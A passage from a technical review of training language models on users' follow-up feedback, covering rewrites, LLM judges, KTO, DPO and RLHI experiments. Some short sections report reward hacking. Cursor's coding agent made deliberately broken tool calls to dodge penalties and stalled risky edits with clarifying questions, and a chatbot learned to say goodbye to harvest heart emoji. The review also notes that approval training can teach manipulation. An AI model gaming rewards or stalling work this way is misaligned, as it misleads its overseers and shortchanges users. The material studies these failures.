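| Rewrite with feedback against original response | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Answer from scratch against original response | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |

The low figures of 19% and 9% are unsurprising, because a scorer shown only the request for pasta will rate a vegan recipe lower. The figures of 48% and 44% are more damaging, because the scorer was given the complaint and still rated the rewrite no higher than an answer written without the complaint.

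The researchers also tried random conversations, where GPT-4o-mini's answer from scratch beat the original response 88% of the time, about as often as for criticised responses. By this measure, complaints weren't a useful way to find the responses most in need of replacement.

However, the experiment has three weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini identified the complaints, and if its labels were as poor here as in the hand-labelled test, most of the messages it labelled as complaints weren't complaints. Nobody filtered out matters of personal taste. The experiment also didn't test revision without feedback, so the original response, rather than the feedback, may have made the rewrite worse.

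Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 examples of each kind. Every example paired the original request with a new answer from GPT-4o-mini. They tested the fine-tuned models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short two-turn questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, whose requests come from real users and are about five times as long. GPT-4 scored the answers.

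| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, random conversations, from scratch | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, criticised responses, from scratch | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, criticised responses, with feedback | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
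| WildChat, random conversations, from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat, criticised responses, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, criticised responses, with feedback | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

On MT-Bench, training on answers rewritten with feedback beat training on fresh answers to the same requests in three of the four cases and tied in the other. On WildBench, it scored lower in all four, by between 4 and 20 points. Mistral still finished far above its starting score, as it did with every set of GPT-4o-mini's answers. Vicuna fell below its starting score, so the rewrites were worse for it than no training.

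Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already specify what the user wants, and that training on rewrites makes a model follow such requests less closely. The training examples support this explanation, because each one pairs a request with an answer that depends on a later message. The model therefore learns, for example, to suggest vegan pasta to people who asked only for pasta. Filtering out personal feedback should reduce the problem, but this experiment didn't test that.

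### Repairs that the judge overlooks

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback improves the model's answers but the scoring fails to detect the improvement. They used 1,000 pieces of real feedback, excluding praise and matters of taste, along with the planted errors described earlier. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B each wrote one revision without the feedback and one with it.

A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then evaluated the responses in two ways. For the repair check, it received the feedback and judged whether each version addressed it. On the real conversations, feedback raised the share of repaired responses from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. For the pairwise judgement, Gemini 3.1 Pro received the conversation and the two versions in random order, without the feedback, and chose the better one or declared a tie.

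| Data and rewriting model | All pairs: judge chose the rewrite with feedback | All pairs: judge chose the revision without feedback | Deciding pairs, where only the rewrite fixed the fault | Deciding pairs: judge chose the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real feedback, Gemini 3 Flash | 32.5% | 55.4% | 215 | 34.0% |
| Real feedback, Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 51.8% | 274 | 54.0% |
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 27.2% | 37.8% | 205 | 54.6% |
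| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 34.3% | 574 | 80.8% |

Across all pairs, the judge mostly chose the revision made without feedback, much as Liu's reward model had favoured fresh answers. That isn't always a mistake, because when both versions fix the fault, the one made without feedback may be better written. The deciding pairs are a clearer test, and in those the judge often chose an answer that was still wrong.

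These choices are frequent enough to reverse the overall result. If the judge had chosen the rewrite in all 215 deciding pairs from Gemini 3 Flash on real feedback, the rewrite would have won about 47% of all the pairs and lost about 42%. The lead would still be narrow because in most pairs the versions don't differ on the fault, and other qualities determine the winner.

A judge comparing two versions of an answer has to notice which one is wrong, so a model that misses an error when revising may also miss it when judging. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen3-8B's deciding pairs, using only planted errors. It chose correctly in 87.7% of the pairs whose error it had fixed without help, but in 72.2% of those whose error it had fixed only with feedback. Qwen3-8B judged its own deciding pairs correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with about 81% for Gemini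 3.1 Pro.

Some errors may be hard for every model, so the result doesn't prove that each model has its own blind spots. Either way, an LLM judge is least reliable on feedback containing information the model couldn't have worked out itself, which is the feedback most worth training on.

When the judge misses a fault, it appears to decide partly on style. Revisions made with feedback changed facts, logic and completeness more, while those made without it changed tone and layout more. To combine the two kinds of change, the researchers took revisions by Gemini 3 Flash that still contained the fault and had the model revise them again, with or without the feedback. The judge chose the version without feedback in 57.3% of cases and the version with it in 28.9%.

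Yet the same judge chose an original response over its corrupted copy, which differed in little except the error, at least 96.6% of the time. The deciding pairs are harder partly because they contain the errors that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't fix alone, but the two versions also differ in many irrelevant ways. A developer can reduce these differences by telling the model to change as little as possible in both versions.

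### How far the reply holds

The real conversations support the reply less well than the planted errors do. The pairwise judge did not have the user's feedback. This is fair for a planted error, because the answer is wrong regardless of the feedback. In a real conversation, the feedback may contain the only evidence of what the user wanted, and a judge without it can reasonably choose the other version. The 34% figure therefore partly reflects missing information. Liu's reward model had the complaint and still rated rewrites no higher than fresh answers, so missing feedback can't fully explain that result.

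The repair check is also partly circular. On real data, a response counts as repaired if it does what the feedback asked, and only one of the two versions was written with access to the feedback. If a user wrongly complained about step 2 of the coat calculation, a response that replaced the correct £60 could pass, while one that kept it would fail. The rises from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53% therefore show that models follow feedback, but not that their answers became more accurate.

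Agreement between the model's labels and human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real feedback, on 63 usable examples. Kappa can be low even when people and the model mostly agree, if nearly all the labels are the same, but 0.24 is still too low to treat the repair rates on real data as exact. Some figures for planted errors are also uncertain, because the paper's text gives Qwen3-8B's repair rates as 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it, both lower than in its detailed table.

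The blind spot also varies with the model that writes the answers. In a smaller test on about 400 planted errors, GPT-OSS-20B wrote both versions, and the judge chose the repaired answer in 95.2% of the deciding pairs. Feedback raised that model's repair rate by only 6.2 points, so there can't have been many such pairs. The result still fits the idea that a judge does well when it is much stronger than the model it judges.

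The tests with planted errors are good evidence that correct feedback helps models repair specific faults, and that judges of general quality miss some of the repairs. Liu and colleagues' results are still a reason for caution about training on the rewrites, because an answer can fix the user's complaint and still be a bad training target for the original request. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training but did not run a training experiment. Liu and colleagues ran training experiments with noisy complaints and older models, and got mixed results.

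### Controls for a developer's own test

The most useful result is a count of the pairs in which only one version fixed the fault, since the other pairs reveal nothing about whether the message helped with it. With 200 conversations and repair rates like those of Gemini 3 Flash on real feedback, the rewrite alone would succeed in about 43 and the revision alone in about 5, which is far outside chance. A split of 15 to 10 could easily be luck and wouldn't justify training. The test should include these controls:

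1. Have the same model write an answer from scratch and a revision without feedback, with as many attempts as the rewrite gets. If the rewrite beats the revision but not the answer from scratch, the message helps but the old response may be doing harm.
2. Run the answer from scratch on random conversations as well, to see whether the criticised responses were worse than usual. It is also worth giving the model a complaint from an unrelated conversation. If that helps as much as the real one, the benefit comes from a prompt to look again.
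3. Write down the specific fault before generating anything, then check each version for it separately. For the coat, the check is whether the answer is £72. Where no such answer exists, give an LLM judge the description of the fault, use a judge stronger than the model that wrote the answers, and have it look for new errors too. A general preference score can be an additional measure, but it shouldn't decide the matter.
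4. Have people who know the subject check a random sample without knowing which version used the feedback. They should first decide whether the complaint was right, then whether each version fixed the fault. Asking them which answer is better overall works less well, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that comparison too difficult for their annotators on long, specialised answers.

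## Rewarding or penalising a single response

The simplest way to train on a follow-up message is to reduce it to a label (good, neutral or bad) and make the response it refers to more or less likely. This requires no second response or rewrite, but it discards most of the message. "That's wrong", "step 3 has an error" and "multiply 60 by 0.2 in step 3" all become *bad*, with no record of where the error is or how to fix it.

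### Three training objectives

A developer can select the good responses based on users' reactions and fine-tune on only those as demonstrations, leaving out the £75 answer. The loss for each response is $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

A policy gradient also uses the bad responses. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, describe a simple version as part of a method they call ReSpect. Each response changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

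$$c \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where the reward $R$ is 1 for a good response, 0 for a neutral one and −0.1 for a bad one. The factor $c$ is 1 unless the reward is negative. For a bad response, $c = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/p$, the response's current probability divided by its probability when the user received it.

Without that factor, a bad response adds $0.1 \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to the loss. The logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training could keep reducing the loss by suppressing a response the model had already stopped giving. The factor removes this incentive. Since $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$, the scaled penalty reduces the ratio $\pi/p$, which can't fall below zero.

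Suppose the model has to write the final price of the coat, which we treat as a single choice for simplicity. It gives £75 a probability of 0.4, £72 a probability of 0.3, and other wrong figures a combined probability of 0.3. It writes £75 and the user objects. The network computes a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. The penalty changes the score for £75 in proportion to $R(1 - \pi)$, multiplied by $c$ if the developer uses scaling.

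| Current probability of £75 | Loss without scaling | Change in score without scaling | Change in score with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.092 | −0.060 | −0.060 |
| 0.04 | −0.322 | −0.096 | −0.0096 |
| 0.004 | −0.552 | −0.0996 | −0.0010 |

With scaling, the penalty weakens as the answer becomes less likely, instead of getting stronger. At the start, praise for the same answer would have raised the score by 0.6, ten times the size of the change from the complaint.

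The penalty is small partly because bad responses outnumbered good ones by two or three to one in the early rounds of ReSpect, and partly because the model learns little from a penalty. If a penalty cuts the probability of the wrong answer, £75, from 0.4 to 0.1 and the other answers keep their proportions, the probability of the correct answer, £72, rises from 0.3 to 0.45, but the probabilities of the other wrong answers also rise by half.

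*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) uses a similar rule. It applies plain fine-tuning to good responses and a scaled penalty to bad ones, but caps the scaling factor at 1. The cap matters when a bad response has become more likely since the user saw it. If its probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.1, the uncapped factor is 100, and one complaint could dominate an update. Both the capped and uncapped rules need the original probability, so developers should store it with each response.

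Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) builds the limit into the loss. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from the change in a response's log-probability relative to a frozen reference model, usually the policy before training:

$$r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The loss is then

$$\lambda_D\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))] \ \text{ for a good response,} \qquad \lambda_U\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))] \ \text{ for a bad one.}$$

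The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so no response can contribute more than its weight, $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$. The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the policy has drifted in general, and the trainer estimates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the response to another prompt. A good response reduces the loss only if its probability rises by more than this general drift.

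With $\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 0$ and a weight of 1, a bad response starts with a loss of 0.5. Once its log-probability has fallen by 20, the loss is 0.12, and after a fall of 50 it is 0.007 and can hardly decrease further. The curve is just as flat where the loss is high, so a response labelled good also has little effect on training if it has become very unlikely under the policy. This protects against wrong labels, but it can also discard correct examples that are hard to learn.

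Ethayarajh's group recommends setting the weights on good and bad examples, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, so that $(\lambda_D n_D) / (\lambda_U n_U)$ lies between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad examples. In the WildChat data of Shi and colleagues, where complaints are far more common than praise, this rule would give a good example about 2.5 to 3.7 times the weight of a bad one.

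In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs pairs of responses. To check that KTO didn't depend on pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with KTO on only one response per prompt. The model's answers beat the reference answers in 63.1% of comparisons, against 60.0% for DPO trained on the full pairs. The difference is within the margin of error, but KTO used 72% less data. However, the good and bad labels came from annotators' rankings, which are cleaner than labels inferred from chat. Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they applied KTO to real users' feedback.

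### ReSpect and the picture game

ReSpect tested all three objectives on live users. In its game, a person and a model see the same ten abstract shapes in different orders. Only the person knows which three to five are targets, and only the model can select or deselect shapes. The person gives instructions such as "select the butterfly", sees what the model selects, and writes the next message. They win if the model has selected all the targets and nothing else within ten turns each.

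The model was IDEFICS2-8B, which reads both images and text. Chen's group first fine-tuned it on 90 successful turns from games between two people, after which it won 31% of its games. After each round of about 330 games, a copy of IDEFICS2-8B without the game training read the messages and labelled the action before each one. It received only the text, so it had to judge whether the person sounded satisfied without interpreting the shapes. A model can understand a message such as "no, that is a bird, try again" even if it plays the game poorly.

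The labels were accurate enough to learn from. More than 90% of the actions labelled good were good, by a count in which the researchers treated truly neutral reactions as acceptable. About 15% of all labels were false negatives, often because the person had silently approved a selection by moving on to the next target.

Six versions of the system played at the same time for three rounds. Half used two labels, good and bad, and the other half added a third, neutral. The best version then played three more rounds. The table gives the percentage of games won.

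| Objective | Labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good responses | 2 | 31.4 | 55.1 | 66.9 | 78.7 | 81.9 |
| Fine-tuning on good responses | 3 | 31.4 | 55.8 | 67.8 | 74.0 | – |
| Policy gradient | 2 | 31.4 | 50.0 | 64.4 | 70.7 | – |
| Policy gradient | 3 | 31.4 | 56.8 | 62.4 | 70.3 | – |
| KTO | 2 | 31.4 | 45.1 | 52.0 | 46.9 | – |
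| KTO | 3 | 31.4 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 66.1 | – |

When the starting model returned in the last round, it won 33% of its games, so the improvement didn't come only from players getting better at giving instructions. Two people playing together won every time.

The model's individual actions improved less. The share of turns in which they matched what a human annotator would have done rose from 31% to 52%, compared with 79% for human players. Many of the extra wins must therefore have come from games in which the person still had to correct the model.

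Fine-tuning on good responses beat both methods that also used the bad ones. With about 330 games per version, its 8-point lead over the policy gradient in round 3 is slightly larger than chance would explain, but the gap between the two fine-tuned versions isn't. The KTO result is less informative because KTO continued from the previous round's model, whereas the other methods restarted from the original weights each time. By the second round, the two-label version had begun to produce meaningless commands such as "deselect select select". Chen and colleagues suspect that the repeated fine-tuning caused this, so the experiment doesn't show that KTO is worse in a single round of training.

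### Why the result may not carry over to chat

Players of the game show approval far more often than users of a chat service. Human annotators judged that players were satisfied with 33% of the starting model's actions, whereas praise is rare in WildChat. Moving on to the next target is also a reliable sign of approval, because a player who wants to win has to correct mistakes, while a chat user can leave them uncorrected.

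Players could also see at once whether the model had selected the right shape. Most people would find a legal summary or a long calculation harder to check, and they may approve a wrong one. The action was a short command, so a negative verdict left little doubt about what was wrong, whereas a chat response can contain dozens of claims. Finally, the model learned only this game, and the researchers think it probably lost some of its other abilities.

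Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied what happens when approval is scarce or misread. The experiment trained a small shopping agent, with 0.6 billion parameters, mostly by fine-tuning it every night on the purchases that simulated users seemed to like. A separate small model judged the users' reactions. On held-out shopping tasks, the agent scored 13 out of 100 before training and about 62 after training on data selected using the true outcomes.

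One version of the judge often labelled messages from users who were politely giving up, such as "thank you so much for trying", as praise. After the first night, three of the five agents trained with it had fallen to scores of 0 to 3, each after training on one to three failed attempts mislabelled this way. The agent had bought nothing in those attempts, and the three agents largely stopped buying. A stricter judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of the five agents trained with it stayed at 53 to 60 for two weeks. But it approved few examples, and by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although their training data had stayed clean.

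Reading reactions accurately also doesn't solve the problem when the user doesn't know the outcome. In a customer-service test where customers couldn't see whether the agent had done the task, 80% of the examples the agent learned from were failures that the customer had thanked it for. A few false labels would probably do less harm to a larger model trained on more varied data. Still, Kongsilp's results show that leaving out bad responses doesn't make fine-tuning safe, because the model is still trained on failures labelled good.

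### Accepted and rejected code

Code editors offer a cleaner verdict, because a programmer either accepts a suggested edit or doesn't. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, apply a policy gradient to these choices in the editor Cursor. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If a suggestion has probability $p$ of acceptance, showing it earns on average

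$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore gains from making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. The size of the penalty sets this threshold, and with ReSpect's rewards of 1 and −0.1 it would be about 9%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length, among other things.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of use, they therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and dismissed fewer. The model had mainly learned when to suggest nothing. A verdict works well for training this because the better alternative to a bad suggestion is already known. In a conversation, the model usually has to say something, and penalising a bad reply doesn't show what a better one would be.

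A model can also learn to seek a reward of zero to avoid a penalty. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, trained Cursor's coding agent on users' reactions and at first discarded any response in which the agent had called a tool incorrectly. The agent learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, because these calls never earned a penalty. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as bad responses. The agent also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which it did until the team changed the reward. A developer who treats unclear cases as neutral should therefore check whether the share of such cases grows during training.

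### Reply length, emoji and other proxies

When users don't say whether a response was good, developers can look for behaviour that tends to accompany satisfaction. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested several of these proxies on 3.1 million responses from BlenderBot, a public chatbot. For each proxy, they trained a classifier to predict whether a response would get, for example, a reply of at least 20 words. The chatbot then generated 20 candidate responses to each message and the classifier chose one, which left the chatbot's weights unchanged.

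| Proxy used to choose the response | Wins minus losses against the original chatbot | Controversial responses | Unfriendly responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies at all | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The reply has at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The reply is joyful and has at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

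Human raters compared the responses, and GPT-3.5 labelled the chatbot's behaviour. Choosing responses to get any reply made the chatbot more controversial without making people prefer it, presumably because provocative responses get replies. Choosing responses to get long replies gave the largest gain in preference but also made the chatbot unfriendly more often. The joy signal improved both preference and behaviour, though Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects.

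In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) went further and trained the company's chatbot on a proxy, the heart emoji that users can attach to a response. About 0.1% of responses receive one. They first trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples, treating every response without a heart as a negative. They then trained the chatbot to score well on this prediction as well as on helpfulness and safety.

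In live tests, a small weight on hearts raised their number by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%, from 0.1% to about 0.128% of responses. The helpfulness score fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the large one. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the small weight and 2.8% with the large one. In some conversations, the chatbot trained with the large weight said goodbye turn after turn.

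*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's AI characters, reports the same bias in thumbs-up reactions. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to a final answer or a flattering farewell, but not to the clarifying question that had made the answer possible. A model trained to predict thumbs-up could also score well by recognising the type of conversation or the user's earlier mood, without assessing the response. Nie and colleagues concluded that such predictions were unfit as a direct reward. They used them only as an additional score for ranking sampled responses, and relied mainly on comparisons by trained annotators. More seriously, training on approval can teach a model to manipulate the people who give that approval.

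### Marks on parts of an answer

Developers can get more information than a single verdict provides by asking about each part of a response. In *Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing*, Lawrence and Riezler (2018) did this for a system that turned questions such as "How many hotels are there in Paris?" into database queries. Ordinary users can't read the query language, so the researchers converted each query into plain statements about the town, the kind of place and the type of question. Users marked each statement right or wrong, which took 16.4 seconds per query on average.

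A script then traced each statement back to the tokens it came from. Training maximised

$$\sum_j \delta_j \log \pi(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x),$$

where $y_j$ is the $j$-th token and $\delta_j$ is 1 if the user marked its statement right and 0 if wrong. For the coat, this would reinforce the discount in steps 1 and 2 and leave the wrong tax in step 3 out of the sum.

Nine people marked 995 queries and found 531 entirely correct. Fine-tuning on those alone raised the system's accuracy (its F1 score) from 57.45 to 57.79, which could be due to chance. The best method based on marks also learned from the correct parts of the other 464 queries and reached 58.44, a small but statistically significant gain. With simulated marks on 22,765 queries, the same method reached 64.41, compared with 63.22 for fine-tuning on only the entirely correct ones. The simulated marks came from comparing each token with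 the correct query, so they were more reliable than people's would be.

Marks work best when a user can judge each part of a response separately, as with a query or a calculation. They are less suited to an essay with a weak argument, which may have no single sentence that is wrong. Even a perfect set of marks only shows where the problem is, so the model still has to find the £12 itself.

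## Turning a correction into a winning and a losing sample

A model can often find the £12 if someone tells it where to look. Given "step 3 has an error", it redoes the multiplication and arrives at £72. The developer then has two responses to the same question. The user's correction implies that the second is better, so the developer can use them as a preference pair.

### The recipe

1. Take from the log a question, the response and the follow-up message that criticises it.
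2. Give all three to a model and have it rewrite the response.
3. Store the question with the rewrite as the winning sample and the criticised response as the losing sample. Leave the follow-up message out.
4. Train the policy on many such pairs.

If the criticised response came late in a conversation, the "question" is everything before it. Kleine Buening and colleagues teach the model token by token rather than on pairs, but they note that in 2024 other groups were already pairing responses from before and after feedback.

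The pair's prompt must leave out the message because the next customer won't send it. A pair that kept "step 3 has an error" in the prompt would train the policy to revise after a complaint, which it can often do already. Without the message, training makes £72 more likely as a first answer. The rewrite must also read like a first answer, so the rewriting prompt in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* forbids any mention of the feedback. Otherwise the policy could learn to open with "You're right, I've fixed step 3" when nobody has complained.

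Removing the message causes a problem when it contained information that the question didn't. A good enough policy can work out £72 from the coat question alone, but it can't tell from a request for pasta that the dish should be vegan. Developers should therefore discard feedback about personal preferences before they build pairs, or keep in the prompt whatever part of that information will also be available in use, such as a user profile.

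### What the DPO loss rewards

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same quantity as KTO, the change $r$ in a response's log-probability relative to the frozen reference model. With $r_w$ for the winning sample $y_w$ and $r_l$ for the losing sample $y_l$, the loss for the pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_w - r_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in KTO and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to a given change. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair can develop like this:

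| State of training | $r_w$ | $r_l$ | Winner's probability, relative to the start | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.693 |
| Winner rises, loser falls | +1 | −3 | 2.7 | 0.513 |
| Both rise | +5 | +1 | 148 | 0.513 |
| Both fall | −2 | −6 | 0.14 | 0.513 |

The formula uses only the difference between the two changes, which is 4 in each of the last three rows. In the bottom row, the £72 answer is seven times less likely than before training, yet the loss is the same as in the second row.

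The loss also doesn't depend on whether the winner is correct. If the rewriting model had answered £66, every number in the table could be the same. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a policy whose responses usually deserve 9 out of 10. Training it on pairs in which the winners deserve 8 and the losers 6 may make it worse, even though every label is right. Pairs whose winner is wrong do more damage, and a later section deals with them.

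The gradient shows which pairs have the most influence. Each training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_l - r_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ starts at 0.5. It falls to 0.40 when the difference is 4 and to 0.02 when it is 40, so a pair that the policy has learned soon carries little weight. If the policy has moved the other way and the difference is −40, the factor is 0.98. A mislabelled pair that contradicts the rest of the data tends to end up with almost full weight for this reason, whereas KTO's loss flattens out for such examples.

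The bracket shows an advantage of light rewrites. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so if two responses begin with the same words, the terms for those words cancel. If the rewrite of the coat answer keeps steps 1 and 2 and changes £15 to £12, training acts only from the first token that differs, after the correct discount. This solves much of the problem of which part to penalise. If the rewriting model rephrases the answer from the first word, nothing cancels, and training lowers the probability of the original's correct steps along with the wrong one.

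### When the winner becomes less likely

The outcome in the bottom row of the table is common. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained a small model, OLMo-1B, on a single prompt to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". During training, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and much of that probability shifted to "Yes".

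They explain this by how a model chooses a token. The model computes a vector for the text so far and scores each token by how well the token's own vector lines up with it. A DPO step moves the text's vector towards the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction removes what the two vectors share, presumably including the part that represents negation, and the remainder can line up with quite different words. In the same way, a pair of coat answers that differ only in "12" and "15" could make some third number more likely.

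The effect also appears with full-length responses. When Razin's group trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse more unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that winners and losers both become much less likely on held-out test data as well as on the training pairs.

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to pairs whose two responses are similar, which sounds like an argument against light rewrites. But the similarity that matters is internal to the model. They add up the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of each response, giving $H_w$ for the winner and $H_l$ for the loser, and compute

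$$\langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

A high score identified the pairs that caused the most displacement, but measures based on shared words did not. Removing these pairs prevented the drop in refusals, and worked better than adding an ordinary fine-tuning term for the winning sample to the loss.

Light rewrites have also worked well. D'Oosterlinck's group had GPT-4 Turbo make small improvements to Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to 32,000 prompts, without any user feedback, and used the originals as losers. They compared these pairs with pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new response, and with two sets in which a judge chose between existing responses. The light revisions produced the best of the four models. With a modified loss that controls whether each response's probability rises or falls, they closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo on the MixEval-Hard benchmark. Developers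 can therefore ask for small changes, provided they track the winners' log-probability on held-out pairs and stop training or filter the pairs when it falls.

### Refining and fine-tuning, 2022 to 2023

Before DPO existed, researchers trained only on the rewrite, the winning sample. The first version of this method appeared in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022). InstructGPT wrote 100 summaries of Reddit posts, and the researchers wrote a comment on each summary. InstructGPT then produced 20 refinements per summary, and a second model picked the one closest in meaning to the comment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce the chosen refinement from the post alone.

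People preferred the resulting summaries to those written by the posts' authors 51% of the time. When the model was fine-tuned on the unrefined summaries instead, the figure was 44%. With 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of 5 points.

Before this, the group tested whether models could use a comment at all. Each test sentence contained up to ten offensive words, and the instruction was to remove up to three particular ones. A refinement counted only if it matched the target sentence exactly. These are the success rates from the repeat of the test in 2023:

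| Model size (parameters) | GPT-3 | Version tuned to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.35 billion | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| About 1.3 billion | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| About 6.7 billion | 8.2% | 6.0% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.8% |

Only the largest models of the time could follow such feedback with any regularity, and even they failed more often than not. That limit no longer holds. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, repaired most of the planted errors described earlier once it was told what the problem was.

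*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) reports the larger study, which used 5,000 posts and comments from hired annotators. Here a language model chose among five refinements by estimating which one followed the comment best. The model fine-tuned on the chosen refinements beat human summaries 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model fine-tuned on the human summaries themselves and 27.3% for one fine-tuned on unrefined summaries. These figures are lower than in 2022 partly because the human summaries were better. People preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit authors' own 72% of the time.

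A second attempt fixed the main fault in 30.8% of cases without the comment and 49.6% with it, and choosing the best of five raised the latter rate to 57.4%. But this choice was hard to automate. The language model's pick beat a random refinement 56% of the time, while the longest refinement did so 65% of the time. A filter that measures general preference may therefore mostly select for length.

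### RLHI: rewrites guided by real users

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* applies the full recipe to WildChat under the name Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was both the policy and the rewriting model. The researchers kept the 1,268 users who had held between 3 and 100 conversations and had given meaningful feedback. A model wrote a profile of up to five preferences from each user's messages, and the training prompt included that profile.

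To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new responses. This weakens the link between complaint and response, because the users were complaining about ChatGPT's responses. If a user complained that ChatGPT's essay was too short, Llama's essay may already have been long enough. In some pairs, therefore, the losing sample never had the fault that the user complained about.

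The researchers filtered the pairs with a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, which also received the user's profile. They discarded a rewrite if it scored lower than the response it replaced. They also removed a pair if the losing sample scored below −1 or had a length below 1,878, or if the two scores differed by more than 1. Short responses and large gaps often come from vague prompts, according to the paper. The length rule would also discard the four-line coat answer and every other short response, even when the complaint is clear.

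Most of the improvement came from filtering. The paper reports that the filtered pairs raised the score by 23.4 points in an evaluation based on real users' conversations and by 17.7 points on standard benchmarks. Without the filter, the gains were 2.5 and 3.3 points. The paper's tables imply slightly different gains for the filtered version, but they are still much larger than the gains without the filter.

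The most informative comparison is with a baseline that used the same process, except that Llama wrote the new response from scratch, without seeing the old one or the complaint. The first three columns below show each model's win percentage against ChatGPT's original responses, as judged by OpenAI's o3 for 100 held-out users.

| Training | Fit to the user's preferences | Following instructions | Overall | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
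|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites from scratch | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with user feedback | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |

The full method gained 19.5 points overall, and the baseline gained 13.8 without using any complaints. On the two standard benchmarks, the baseline achieved nearly the same gain as the full method. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something both versions share. This is probably the reward model, since training on pairs filtered by it teaches the policy to produce responses that it scores highly.

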